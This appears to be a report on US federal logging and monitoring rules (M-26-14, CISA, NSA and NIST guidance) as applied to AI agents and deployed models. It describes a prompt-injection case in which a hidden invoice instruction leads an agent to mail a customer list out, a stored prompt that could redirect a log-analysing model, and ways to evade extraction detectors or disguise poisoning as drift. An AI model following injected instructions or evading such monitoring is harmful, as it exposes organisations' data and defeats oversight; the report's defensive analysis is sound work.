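| Identify changes to privilege levels | Nothing |
| Identify changes to infrastructure | Nothing |
| Monitor activity that security tools find suspicious | An alert, if a tool checks outgoing mail |
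| Hunt for known signs of compromise | The outsider's address, if it is on a list |
| Hunt for anomalous system or user activity | A new recipient, if the agent rarely writes to strangers |
| Determine how much data an incident affected, and what kind | The customer list, if the mail server records attachments |
| Determine how the attacker got in and moved around | The hidden instruction, if the agency kept what the agent read |
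| Generate automated alerts for all of the above | An alert on any of these signs |

The duty to determine how an attacker got in could cover more than Vought may have intended. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker gets in through a piece of text. The invoice might still be in a mailbox, but an attacker could also put the instruction on a web page and delete it an hour later. Read literally, M-26-14 could therefore require an agency to keep the text its AI agents read. An agency thinking only of laptops and firewalls is unlikely to interpret it that way.

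Young's table was more explicit in places, although she signed it more than a year before ChatGPT's release. One example was a mail server that records each message's sender, recipients, subject and attachment names, which would expose the invoice agent's email. She also required logs of web applications' requests and responses, including the data inside them. People usually reach a chatbot through a web application, with the prompt in the request and the answer in the response, so an agency that hosted its own chatbot arguably had to record prompts and answers. How long it had to keep them is unclear, because Young listed the normal retention periods and the 72-hour limit on packet captures in the same entry.

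Young's highest tier also required behaviour analytics covering "all user and non-user accounts", which would include an agent's own account. M-26-14 requires logs that support the search for anomalies but does not specify behaviour analytics, and it mentions machine learning only at the top of its scale. However, few agencies had reached Young's highest tier, so most had not put much of what Vought withdrew into practice.

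### Levels, percentages and dates

M-26-14 rates each information system on five elements, from Level 0 (ineffective) to Level 4 (optimal). A system's overall level is its lowest level on any element, and each agency reports what percentage of its systems are at each level.

The deadlines run from the publication of the Logging Reference Architecture, CISA's guide to meeting the memorandum. CISA had 90 days to produce the guide and published it on the ninetieth, 20 August 2026. Agencies then had another 90 days, until 18 November, to submit a logging plan to OMB and CISA. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) gives the same date. The deadlines for the first three levels are 120, 180 and 320 days after 20 August.

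| Element | Level 1: 18 December 2026 | Level 2: 16 February 2027 | Level 3: 6 July 2027 | Level 4: no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets listed in a central inventory | 70% | 80%, updated daily | 90%, updated daily | 95%, updated daily |
| Listed assets with the required logs | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Minimum requirements covered by alerts | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% | At least 95% |
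| Retention | Retrievable for 6 months | Retrievable for 12 months | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |
| Protection of logs | Stored | Encrypted in storage | Also encrypted in transit, with regular hashing | Also temporary access rights and double approval for disposal |

Level 1 requires little. Its target for alerts is "under 50%" with no lower limit, so a system with a single useful alert could qualify. It also requires no encryption, whereas Young's first tier required cryptographic protection against tampering.

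The retention figures conflict with another part of the memorandum. The minimum requirements, in Appendix B, include keeping retained logs searchable for at least six months. Analysts can use searchable data immediately, while retrievable data may need preparation first, such as being moved out of cold storage. But Appendix C requires only three months of searchable logs for Level 3, the highest level with a deadline. An agency could therefore report in July 2027 that every system had reached Level 3 on time while its logs were searchable for only half the period required in Appendix B.

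In *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, Sean Barmettler (2026) notices the same mismatch and advises agencies to design for six months. That is the safer reading because Appendix B states an obligation, while Appendix C measures progress. But Vought set no deadline for meeting the six-month minimum and required only that an agency's first plan provide for it, so the only dated target for searchable logs is three months. The gap matters most when an agency discovers a breach after four or five months. The agency would still have the records, because Level 3 requires it to keep them for a year, but it might have to restore them before searching for the intruder.

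The deadlines could also move earlier. CISA must review the Reference Architecture at least once a year. Whenever it announces a new version, agencies have 60 days to reach Level 2 and 120 days to reach Level 3. A new version on 1 February 2027 would make Level 3 due on 1 June, five weeks before the original deadline. Vought does not explain which date would apply.

None of these levels directly measures progress towards Zero Trust. Vought requires the Reference Architecture to align with CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model. Under that model's overall rating for visibility, an agency at the lowest stage collects a limited set of logs by hand, and one at the highest monitors the whole organisation centrally and applies advanced analysis. Confusingly, both scales use the names Initial, Advanced and Optimal. A system is Advanced under M-26-14 if it meets the figures for Level 3, while CISA's model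 describes its Advanced stage without percentages, so an agency could easily be Advanced on one scale and not on the other.

NIST also has not settled whether its general guide to log management should map directly to Zero Trust. In a draft revision, it put that question to reviewers on behalf of OMB and CISA. The existing guide has not been meaningfully updated in two decades, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. Mondaq therefore expects M-26-14 to become a benchmark for companies, although it binds only the federal government.

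### Whether an AI agent would be counted

The logging percentages in M-26-14 cover only inventoried assets, so the guaranteed share of all assets with the required logs is lower. At Level 3, 90% of a system's assets must be in the inventory, and 90% of those must have the required logs, which guarantees logs for 81% of all assets. The same calculation gives 35% at Level 1, 64% at Level 2 and about 90% at Level 4.

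Suppose a system has 1,000 assets, 20 of which are AI agents. It can reach Level 3 on coverage with 900 assets in the inventory and logs for 810 of them. All 20 agents could be among the 190 without logs. This could easily happen unintentionally if a team stops at 90%, because agents are newer and harder to log than laptops. An agency also can't know that it has listed 90% of its assets without an independent estimate of the total. GAO found that several departments had not fully identified the actors on their networks, which makes such estimates doubtful.

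It is also unclear whether the 20 agents would count as assets, because M-26-14 refers to inventories of hardware and software. If an agent runs on an agency's own server, the software inventory should include the program that runs it. But one copy of a program can run ten agents, each with different instructions and permissions, and the inventory may show a single entry. The memorandum covers an agent inside a vendor's cloud service if the vendor runs the service on the agency's behalf, but the inventory could omit that agent, as the NSA's could.

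Short-lived agents are another difficulty. An agent may start several others to share a task, and each may finish within minutes. An inventory that updates once a day, as Levels 2 to 4 require, could miss all of them. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop called for more suitable records that detail models, agents, identities, data sources and outside suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

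Even an agent with its own entry might have few logs. M-26-14 measures coverage by whether a system has the logs "required by the Agency Logging Plan", and each agency writes its own plan. If the plan requires only login records for the invoice agent, the agent counts as covered once those records are searchable and retrievable. The eleven activities should prevent such a minimal plan, but only if the people who write and review it consider what an investigator would need to know about an agent.

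### What the Reference Architecture adds on AI

Vought asked CISA to discuss using AI to improve monitoring and investigation. CISA appears to have also provided guidance on logging AI systems, which he had not requested. By Barmettler's account, agencies should log user prompts, system prompts, model outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and model lineage. A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Lineage is the record of where a model came from, including its version and any further training. The logs should contain enough context to distinguish normal behaviour from attempts to manipulate the model or bypass its safeguards.

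For the invoice agent, this would fill most of the gaps in the table of eleven activities. A log of what the agent received would contain the hidden instruction, and a log of its actions would show the email. Recording the model's version would help an investigator find other agents that might be vulnerable to the same attack. But "user prompts" might not include the invoice, because the user may have typed only a request to summarise the day's post. An agency that took the phrase literally would log that harmless request but not the hidden instruction.

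Barmettler's summary is short, and his employer, Swish, has an interest in presenting the rules as demanding because it sells assessments of agencies' readiness for M-26-14. The legal force of the AI guidance is also uncertain. Vought writes that agencies "must adhere" to the Reference Architecture, while Barmettler calls it a "decision framework" and says agencies should log AI systems. Since the maturity model has no separate measure for AI logs, whether an agency collects them will probably depend on its own plan.

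Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* quotes the Reference Architecture on using AI to analyse logs. CISA treats an AI tool's output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. If a tool reads 10,000 log entries and writes a timeline in which an attacker took over a mail account at 14:05, the entries are the evidence and the timeline is an interpretation of them. An agency should "preserve the relationship between the original record and the derived output" and keep enough information for someone to reproduce or challenge the result.

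CISA also wants humans to review any action with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences. This is more cautious than the Department of War's capability 7.6, under which AI would drive access decisions with no stated role for human review. Human review slows the response, so an attacker may finish while an analyst is still reading the alert. An agency could reduce that delay by letting the tool pause one connection automatically while a person decides whether to lock an employee's account.

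The distinction between records and derived data is harder to apply when an AI agent both investigates and acts. If an agent concludes that an account is compromised and then blocks it, the conclusion is derived data, but the block is an event and needs its own original record. Stored prompts also create a risk for the AI tools that read them. A log of the invoice agent's input contains the hidden instruction word for word, and a second model that analyses the log might follow it. Preventing the analysis tool from changing evidence, which Barmettler lists among CISA's conditions, would limit the damage.

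Much of CISA's general advice also applies to agents. A connected log source can still be useless if its records arrive late or lack important fields. For example, a record might show that an agent called the mail tool but omit the recipient and the attachment. CISA also warns against using the SIEM as the only store, because it may process a record on arrival without keeping a complete copy. This warning makes sense for sample filters like the NSA's for activity 7.1.2.

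### Whether to keep every prompt

The best reason to record prompts in full is that an investigator often cannot recreate them. Participants in the NIST workshop noted that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, so running an agent again may not reproduce an incident. They also noted that monitoring networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, separates interactions involving prompts and approvals from those involving tool calls, and requires that auditors be able to link the two.

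Privacy is the most serious objection to full recording. An employee in a benefits office might paste a claimant's medical letter into a chatbot and ask for a summary. Recording the full exchange would put a second copy of the letter in a system that security staff can search. After a suspected breach, the agency must also give CISA and the FBI relevant logs on request, as far as the law allows. Young saw a similar danger in 2021 and required agencies to encrypt the contents of web requests and to watch for misuse of the data. Under M-26-14's maturity model, a system can reach Level 1 with its prompts in plain text, although other laws may well forbid that.

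Vought requires the Reference Architecture to include guidance on keeping logs from capturing or exposing data unlawfully, and Barmettler reports that it covers minimising and redacting data. Redaction works well for a claimant's name, but it can destroy evidence. Software that removed every email address from the invoice agent's logs would also remove the outsider's. For agents with access to sensitive data, encrypting the full text and storing it away from the SIEM seems better, provided analysts need approval to open it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a design that combines privacy with tamper evidence, which makes any later change to a log visible. These aims can conflict, because lawfully deleting a claimant's letter also changes the log. An agency could store the letter elsewhere and keep a hash of it in the log, so that deleting the letter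 would not change the log.

Records law complicates deletion. Vought notes that his retention periods do not override other obligations, including the schedules that govern how long agencies keep federal records. A prompt might be such a record. Under the test in the National Archives' *Federal Records Management*, a working file is a record if the agency made it available to employees other than its creator for official purposes and it contains unique information that helps explain the agency's policies, decisions or actions. A request to shorten an email would almost certainly not be a record. A prompt containing an official's comments on a draft rule could be one if colleagues used the comments in their work.

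It is less clear whether an agency makes a prompt available "for official purposes" when it only lets security analysts search the log. The examples in the test, such as approval, comment and follow-up, suggest that the phrase refers to ordinary agency business. But the National Archives treats copies as separate records when they serve separate purposes, so an agency should not assume it can delete its log copy after a year.

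Cost depends heavily on whether an agency stores repeated text. A language model usually has no memory between calls, so the agent's software sends it the whole conversation again after each tool call. Suppose a session has 200 tool calls and each adds 2 kilobytes, roughly a page of text. Storing each new page once takes 400 kilobytes. Storing the model's full input every time takes 2 + 4 + … + 400 kilobytes, or about 40 megabytes, 100 times as much. At 1,000 sessions a day, six months of logs would take about 73 gigabytes by the first method and 7.3 terabytes by the second. An agency that avoids the repetition can probably afford the storage, although SIEM vendors often charge by volume, which could make even the smaller amount expensive.

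CISA advises agencies to keep what analysts need quickly in fast storage and move the rest somewhere cheaper. The Reference Architecture describes keeping all telemetry in expensive long-term storage as "often unnecessary and unsustainable", according to Federal News Network. For the invoice agent, the SIEM could hold a short record of each tool call, with the identity, recipient and attachment, while an encrypted archive held the full text. An agency could keep much less for a chatbot that can't use tools or open agency files.

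Appendix B's six-month rule requires all "retained logs" to be searchable, meaning usable without further preparation, and makes no exception for prompts. An archive that analysts must first unlock and restore may not qualify. An agency could meet the rule with cheap storage that is still searchable, but making six months of prompts easier to search also exposes more of people's private information to analysts.

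## NSA guidance on monitoring a deployed model

Monitoring is simpler for an organisation that runs an AI model on its own servers than for one whose agents open files and send mail, because the model only receives and returns text. Suppose an insurer buys a language model from a developer and installs it in its own data centre. Staff use it to sort motor claims, and customers use it to ask what their policies cover. The insurer controls the server, the model file and the logs, so it can record almost anything, and the main difficulty is knowing what to look for.

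The main US advice for this case is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It was the centre's first publication, and NSA intended it for owners of national security systems and for defence companies that run models built by someone else. The advice is not binding. It doesn't apply to organisations that use a model someone else deploys, so it wouldn't cover an insurer that sent its queries to a developer's hosted service.

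### The advice of April 2024

The NSA recommends applying Zero Trust frameworks to the design of an AI system. This includes assuming a breach, a principle the agency set out in its 2021 introduction, *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model*. For a model server, this means having a system for detecting incidents, a way to block a suspect user immediately, and a way to cut all inbound connections to the model in an emergency.

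The NSA labels many recommendations with codes from CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a general list of minimum practices, but it does not link any of this monitoring guidance to a particular Zero Trust pillar or capability. An organisation has to work out itself how the guidance fits its Zero Trust plan.

The NSA advises logging "inputs, outputs, intermediate states, and errors", with automated alerts. It gave this advice more than two years before CISA's logging guide for civilian agencies covered prompts and outputs. The NSA doesn't define "intermediate states". For a language model, the phrase could mean any working text the model writes before its answer, which takes little storage, or the numbers that the model's internal layers compute. A model with 80 layers, each producing 8,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of one), would generate about 1.3 gigabytes for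 a 1,000-token answer, which is more than most organisations could keep for every customer's question.

The NSA also advises watching for "high frequency or repetitive inputs", which may come from an automated attack, and for attempts to extract data from the model or collect its answers in bulk. It recommends alerts for "oracle-style" attacks, in which an attacker submits inputs to learn about the model from its responses. The guidance gives no thresholds for any of these, and no method for distinguishing bulk collection from heavy legitimate use.

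The NSA gives more concrete advice on protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The NSA recommends requiring two people to approve access, storing the weights in an isolated part of the network, encrypting them, and keeping the encryption keys in separate hardware. These measures are mostly preventive. For monitoring, it recommends continuous scans for tampering, checks for unauthorised changes to the model's settings, and user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) to detect insider threats.

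The sheet appears to remain in its first version. The NSA's guidance on AI supply chains still refers readers to it, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* dates that guidance to March 2026. The agency has also supplemented the sheet. For example, NSA (2026) and its partners released separate guidance in April 2026 on systems that act through tools. The centre has changed its name, and NSA (2026) calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center in an October release.

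### Later advice on drift

In May 2025, NSA (2025) and most of the same partners published *AI Data Security*, which builds on the 2024 sheet. It covers data drift, in which the data a model receives changes over time and no longer resembles its training data. If the insurer trained its model mostly on petrol cars, a growing share of electric cars would gradually make its repair cost estimates less accurate. The NSA regards drift as natural and expected. It recommends monitoring inputs and outputs, comparing new data statistically with the training data, and retraining regularly on current data.

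In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and partners including the NSA's centre issued principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical processes such as water treatment. The principles, which are also voluntary, recommend logging a model's inputs and outputs, setting limits for safe behaviour, and identifying the AI in logs separately from users and machines. They also advise operators to know how many false alarms a system raises for each real event it detects. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the NSA later issued Zero Trust advice for the same kind of equipment.

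### One server, item by item

The table matches six things an operator might monitor to the Department of War's capabilities. The numbers come from the NSA's list of target-level activities, and how well each capability fits is inferred from those activities. The insurer does not have to follow these capabilities, but a military command running the same server would have to.

| What to monitor | Capability | Fit |
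|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | 4.4, which includes file activity monitoring | Good |
| Query volume | 7.1 for logs; 7.3 and 7.4 for baselines | Good for one busy account, poor for many quiet ones |
| Inputs | 7.1 for logs; 4.6 for sensitive data | Partial |
| Outputs | 7.1 for logs; 4.6 for sensitive data | Partial |
| Model version | 2.3 for file integrity; 3.3 for approved code | Good, if the weights count as code |
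| Changes in accuracy | None | None |

Zero Trust monitoring fits the weights best because they are a file, and Zero Trust has many tools for protecting files. If an administrator's account copies the weights at 3 a.m., file activity monitoring should record it. An intruder who takes over the program that runs the model is harder to catch, since that program reads the weights every time it starts. The intruder still has to send the weights out of the network. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending all of it in one day would stand out in outgoing traffic, but sending 1.4 gigabytes a day for 100 days would stand out much less. Tracking outgoing data by asset and identity, as CISA and its partners advise, would help detect such transfers.

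The insurer could also set a baseline for each user's query volume, like the one for the human resources employee's daily count of staff records. Customers would have to log in so that the insurer could tell who was sending each query.

Capability 7.1 covers application logs, which can include prompts and answers. Logging these raises the same cost and privacy problems that civilian agencies face. Capability 4.6 covers data loss prevention, software that checks material for sensitive content before letting it through. CISA and its partners recommend using such software on both prompts and outputs. It could stop the model from giving one customer another's bank details, but it wouldn't catch the model wrongly telling a customer that a policy covers flood damage, because that answer contains nothing sensitive.

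The model's version is easy to check in principle. The NSA recommends keeping a hash of each release in a tamper-proof place, and file integrity monitoring can compare the running copy with it. However, Activity 3.3.1 concerns "approved binaries and code", and a component could decide that a file of model weights is neither. The hash also detects changes only to the files it was computed from. If someone edits the model's standing instructions so that it marks every claim as low risk, the weights and their hash stay the same. The NSA's advice to monitor configuration settings covers this case, as long as the organisation treats those instructions as a setting.

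No capability covers model accuracy. The baselines in the seventh pillar record who connects, when, and what they reach, but the server's logs can't show whether the model's answers are right. Activity 3.3.4, "Continual Validation", sits among activities on approved code and software vulnerabilities, and a component would have to interpret it very broadly to cover accuracy. A command could plausibly complete all 91 target-level activities while its model's answers got steadily worse.

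### Copying a model through permitted queries

An attacker who can't access a model's weights can still copy much of what it does by sending it thousands of questions, saving the answers, and training another model to answer the same way. Researchers call this model extraction. Every query comes from a valid account and is for something the account is allowed to have, so it passes the policy decision point's checks.

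The NSA's warning signs would expose someone trying to copy a model by sending it 100,000 similar questions in a weekend. If the same person varied the wording and spread the questions over 50 accounts and 100 days, each account would send only 20 a day, and per-user risk scores would probably never rise.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a way around this problem. They ignore individual accounts and compare a whole batch of recent queries with past traffic. A small language model first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then computes a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

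MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different past queries, y and y′ are different new ones, and k measures how similar two queries are. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, queries resemble each other as much across the batches as within them, and the score is close to zero. If some of the new queries serve a different purpose, similarity across the batches falls and the score rises.

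Liu and colleagues compared pairs of harmless batches 1,000 times and set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of the comparisons fell below, so the detector needs no examples of attacks. They tested it on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries came from four published copying methods and included medical questions and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included film reviews, news stories and real chatbot conversations. Each batch, or window, contained 1,500 queries.

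| Share of copying queries in the window | MMD detector | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the centre of normal traffic, was the most sensitive of six rival methods at the 5% level. Liu and colleagues still prefer their own detector because it raises so few false alarms. Its threshold at the 95th percentile would suggest a false alarm rate nearer 5%. The actual rate is lower, probably because the detector averages each new window's score over 20 samples of past traffic, which smooths out chance variation, while the threshold was based on comparisons of single pairs.

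Operators need to know how common attacks are to interpret these rates, as CISA and its partners point out for industrial systems. Suppose a service receives 1.5 million queries a day, divided into 1,000 windows, and copying queries make up 5% of one window. The MMD detector would catch the attack 59% of the time and raise about three false alarms a day, so roughly one alert in six would be genuine and analysts could keep up. Mahalanobis distance would raise about 142 false alarms a day, and analysts would soon ignore its alerts because only one in 200 would be genuine.

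However, the window has to be large. On five of the pairings, Liu and colleagues found that detection at the 5% level fell from 74.4% with 1,500 queries to 1.2% with 100. Few of the insurer's customers would send 1,500 questions, so the insurer would have to pool traffic from many accounts. An alert would then identify a window of traffic rather than a person. Zero Trust controls are applied to identities, so an analyst would still have to find perhaps 75 copying queries among 1,425 ordinary ones before blocking anybody.

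The detector also depends on clean records of past traffic. When copying queries made up 5% of the supposedly harmless reference data, false alarms rose to 62.7% and detection at the 5% level fell to 0.3%. Even 1% contamination cut that detection rate from 59.7% to 31.0%. As with behaviour baselines trained on old logs, a copyist who was already active when the insurer collected its reference data could pass as normal.

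Evasion was less damaging in the one setting Liu and colleagues tried, a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. When the attacker chose queries that looked more like normal traffic, detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. A better-resourced attacker might avoid that trade-off, and Liu and colleagues do not present the detector as a complete defence. They tested it only on stored datasets, using just the text of the queries, and not on a live service.

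On a live service, the detector would also respond to any change in what people ask. After a severe hailstorm, thousands of the insurer's customers might ask about dented roofs in the same afternoon, and the score would rise even though nobody was copying anything. Liu and colleagues recommend recalibrating as normal traffic changes, but queries used for copying could enter the reference data each time.

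### When accuracy falls

Drift causes a similar confusion in the model's answers. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) explains that a drop in accuracy may be the whole purpose of an attack. It describes attackers moving from conventional aims, such as gaining more powerful permissions, to manipulating what AI systems produce. A security team that leaves accuracy to the data scientists could miss such an attack.

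The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. But its first example of drift, a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, can be abrupt. If a garage's software made that switch overnight, the insurer's model would receive a mileage of about 16,000 for a car that had done 10,000, and its estimates would get worse that morning without any attack. The NSA says only "more likely", so the example doesn't refute the rule, but it shows how easily an innocent fault can be mistaken for an attack.

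Mistaking an attack for drift is more dangerous than the reverse. An attacker can act slowly so that the changes look like drift, and retraining, the usual remedy for drift, can let the attacker influence the model. If the insurer retrains its model every month on recent claims, someone could gradually shift its estimates by submitting a few false claims each month. The NSA advises protecting and checking new data as carefully as the original training data, but a false claim that passes the insurer's ordinary fraud checks would probably pass the checks on new data too.

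The way an organisation measures accuracy can also hide an abrupt change. The insurer learns the true cost of a repair only when the garage sends its bill, perhaps weeks later. If it then plots a 30-day average, a sudden fall from 95% to 80% caused by an attack looks like drift, because the average declines by half a percentage point a day for a month.

The NSA also recommends storing a hash of each release and running a full evaluation before deploying a new version. Used together, these would give a better test than speed. The insurer could repeat the evaluation every week on a fixed set of old claims with known costs.

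- If the hash no longer matches, someone has changed the model file, and the security team should investigate at once.
- If the hash matches but the score on the old claims has dropped, the likeliest cause is a change in the settings, the standing instructions or the surrounding software.
- If both are unchanged, the new claims are different, and the insurer has to find out whether the cause is a storm, a change of units or a fraudster.

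This test would not detect poisoned training data that was already in the approved release, because the hash would match and the score would not change.

An operator doesn't always need to know the cause before acting. CISA and its partners advise operators of industrial systems to set thresholds at which they stop relying on the AI and return to conventional controls. The insurer could do the same by sending claims to human staff whenever the model's error rate passed a set limit. This limits the damage from both drift and attack, but it also gives an attacker an easy way to slow the business down, by submitting enough misleading claims to push the error rate over the limit and send every claim back to the staff.

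## NIST's controls and identity work for AI systems

The NSA advises organisations to log a deployed model's inputs and outputs, but leaves them to decide what each record should contain. NIST covers this in Special Publication 800-53, its general catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls and enhancements. A control is a safeguard, such as locking an account after several failed logins, and an enhancement is an addition that strengthens a control. NIST also publishes three minimum sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm respectively. Civilian agencies must start from one of these sets and can then adjust it to suit the system.

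Many of these safeguards produce the evidence that a policy engine uses under Special Publication 800-207.

### What the catalogue requires for monitoring

| Control | What the organisation has to do | Minimum sets |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | Choose which events to log, explain why they would support an investigation, and review the choice | All |
| AU-3, content of audit records | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved | All |
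| AU-9, protection of audit information | Guard logs and logging tools against unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and alert someone if these occur | All |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep evidence of who performed certain actions that is strong enough to defeat a denial | High only |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Watch for attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use, and analyse anomalies | All |

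Under AU-2, each organisation writes its own list of events to log, so an agency could in principle comply without logging a single tool call. But it must also explain why those events would be enough to investigate an incident afterwards. An agency that logged only the invoice agent's logins would struggle to do that. This requirement is a better safeguard than the NSA's sample SIEM filter, but it works only if the person reviewing the explanation knows how agents go wrong.

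Under AU-3, the record of the invoice agent's email would show that an account sent a message through the approved mail server at 9:14 and that the server accepted it. The record would not have to include the text the agent had just read. An enhancement in the moderate and high sets lets the organisation add its own fields, which could include that text or a link to it.

AU-9 matters more for an agent than for most software, because an agent with wide permissions may be able to edit the records of its own actions. Only the high set includes the enhancements for storing logs on a separate system and protecting them cryptographically, so under the low and moderate sets an organisation can keep logs on the machine that produced them.

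AU-10 covers actions by a person or by a process acting for a person, so its wording already fits delegation to an agent. The organisation chooses which actions the control covers, such as approving a payment. SI-4 also lets the organisation set its own monitoring objectives. An organisation could treat an agent's first message to an unknown outside address as a sign of attack, or it could monitor only its firewalls.

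The identity control IA-2, which is in all three of NIST's minimum sets, requires an organisation to identify each user and associate that identity with any process acting for the user. IA-9, which requires it to identify services and applications themselves, is in none of the sets. An agency can therefore meet its minimum requirements with logs that record which employee each agent acts for without identifying the agent itself.

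### The AI profile and the overlays

NIST has two projects that adapt its general security guidance to AI. The broader one is IR 8596, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which follows the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risk. The framework places producing log records under "Protect" and continuous monitoring under "Detect". Both are outcomes, so an organisation still has to choose the controls that achieve them.

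Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) divide their profile into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. This split avoids the confusion in NIST's 2020 publication between monitoring AI and using AI to monitor. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. In March, its page for the profile listed no later version. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reported that NIST expected to issue a full public draft later in 2026.

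The second project, a set of control overlays, is closer to what an engineer needs. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and guidance, derived by adjusting a minimum set. NIST proposed them in August 2025 for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents and AI development. Digital Health Insights gives office copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents. The multi-agent overlay is for agents that coordinate to complete a longer task.

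The most detailed draft is an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, which NIST (2026) released in January for a workshop. The overlay covers models such as those that screen job applicants or forecast when a machine will break down. The outline proposes few changes to logging and detection. It lists AU-2, SI-4, continuous monitoring and the review of audit records among the controls that the overlay might include. A sample table shows which parts of 11 controls and enhancements NIST would alter, and the requirement would stay the same in all of them. For automated real-time analysis, an enhancement of SI-4, NIST would rewrite only the discussion, the text that explains a control.

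In its altered discussion of the least privilege control, NIST proposes that an organisation set minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". This can be useful because an administrator who read only the general catalogue might not think of a model as something that holds access rights.

The outline's lists, which NIST describes as incomplete, omit AU-3, AU-9 and AU-10. Omitting AU-3 and AU-9 matters little because NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate set, which includes them but not AU-10. Omitting AU-10 hardly matters for a model that forecasts breakdowns, since the model takes no action that anyone could later deny. It would matter a great deal in the overlay for agents, where the same assumption would make evidence of who acted optional.

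That volume, IR 8605D, is the last of the five in NIST's planned order and covers both single and multiple agents. NIST intended to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026, release the others through 2026 and 2027, and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on 20 October 2026 and renamed the project after the executive order on "super intelligence". It still offers the January outline for download and describes the agent overlays as proposed. It announces no new drafts, although the first two were due more than three months earlier.

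### When an agent uses an employee's login

In August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST wrote in *Back to the Future* that people commonly give agents their own personal and work credentials. This is the quickest way to get an agent working, but a server that receives the agent's request can then record only the employee's name, however good its logging is.

When an AI agent acts under an employee's account, the log doesn't show which of them was responsible. If a customer list leaves the company under a clerk's account, the clerk may have stolen it, or an invoice with hidden text may have misled the clerk's agent into sending it. An innocent clerk therefore can't prove that the agent did it, while a guilty clerk can blame the agent. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, makes the same point about federal agencies in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies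 need for autonomous AI*, and adds that the agent might have been doing its assigned task in an unexpected way.

When an agent runs on a clerk's own laptop, which NIST describes as common and convenient, an investigator cannot use the network address or device to distinguish the agent's actions from the clerk's. Timing may help a little, since no person opens 40 files in a second, but a single email looks much the same whether the agent or the clerk sends it.

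The usual remedy is to give the agent its own identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, adds a distinction based on whom the agent works for. An agent that works for the whole business, such as one that sorts support tickets, should act under its own identity alone. An agent doing a task for one person should send that person's identity with each request as well as its own, so that it can do only what both it and the person are allowed to do.

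If the clerk may read invoices, open the customer list and send mail anywhere, and the agent may read invoices and send mail inside the company, then the agent acting for the clerk may do only what both are allowed to do, which is read invoices and send internal mail. The agent can't forward the customer list to an outsider, even though the clerk could. The company loses this protection if it tries to save time by giving the agent all of the clerk's permissions.

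### One delegated request

At 9:12 the clerk asks the invoice agent to summarise the morning's post. The agent runs on a company server under its own identity and needs to open invoice 4471.

1. The agent proves its identity to the company's authorisation server and presents evidence that the clerk has logged in.
2. The authorisation server checks what each of them may do and issues a token, a short-lived digital pass. The token names the clerk as the person and the agent as the one acting, and allows only the reading of invoices until 9:17.
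3. The agent presents the token to the invoice store, which checks it and opens the file.
4. The authorisation server and the invoice store each write a record, and both records carry the same task number.

OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access without sharing a password, already has an extension suited to the second step. The extension's tokens can hold the clerk's identity in a "subject" field and the agent's in an "actor" field.

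| Field | Agent with the clerk's login | Agent with a delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Event and outcome | Invoice 4471 opened | Invoice 4471 opened |
| Time and place | 9:13, invoice store | 9:13, invoice store |
| Source | Clerk's laptop or agent's server | Agent's server |
| Person | Clerk | Clerk |
| Agent | Missing | Invoice agent 3, with its model version |
| Authority | Everything the clerk may do | Read invoices until 9:17 |
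| Task | Missing | Number linked to the clerk's request |
| Approval | Missing | None needed for reading |
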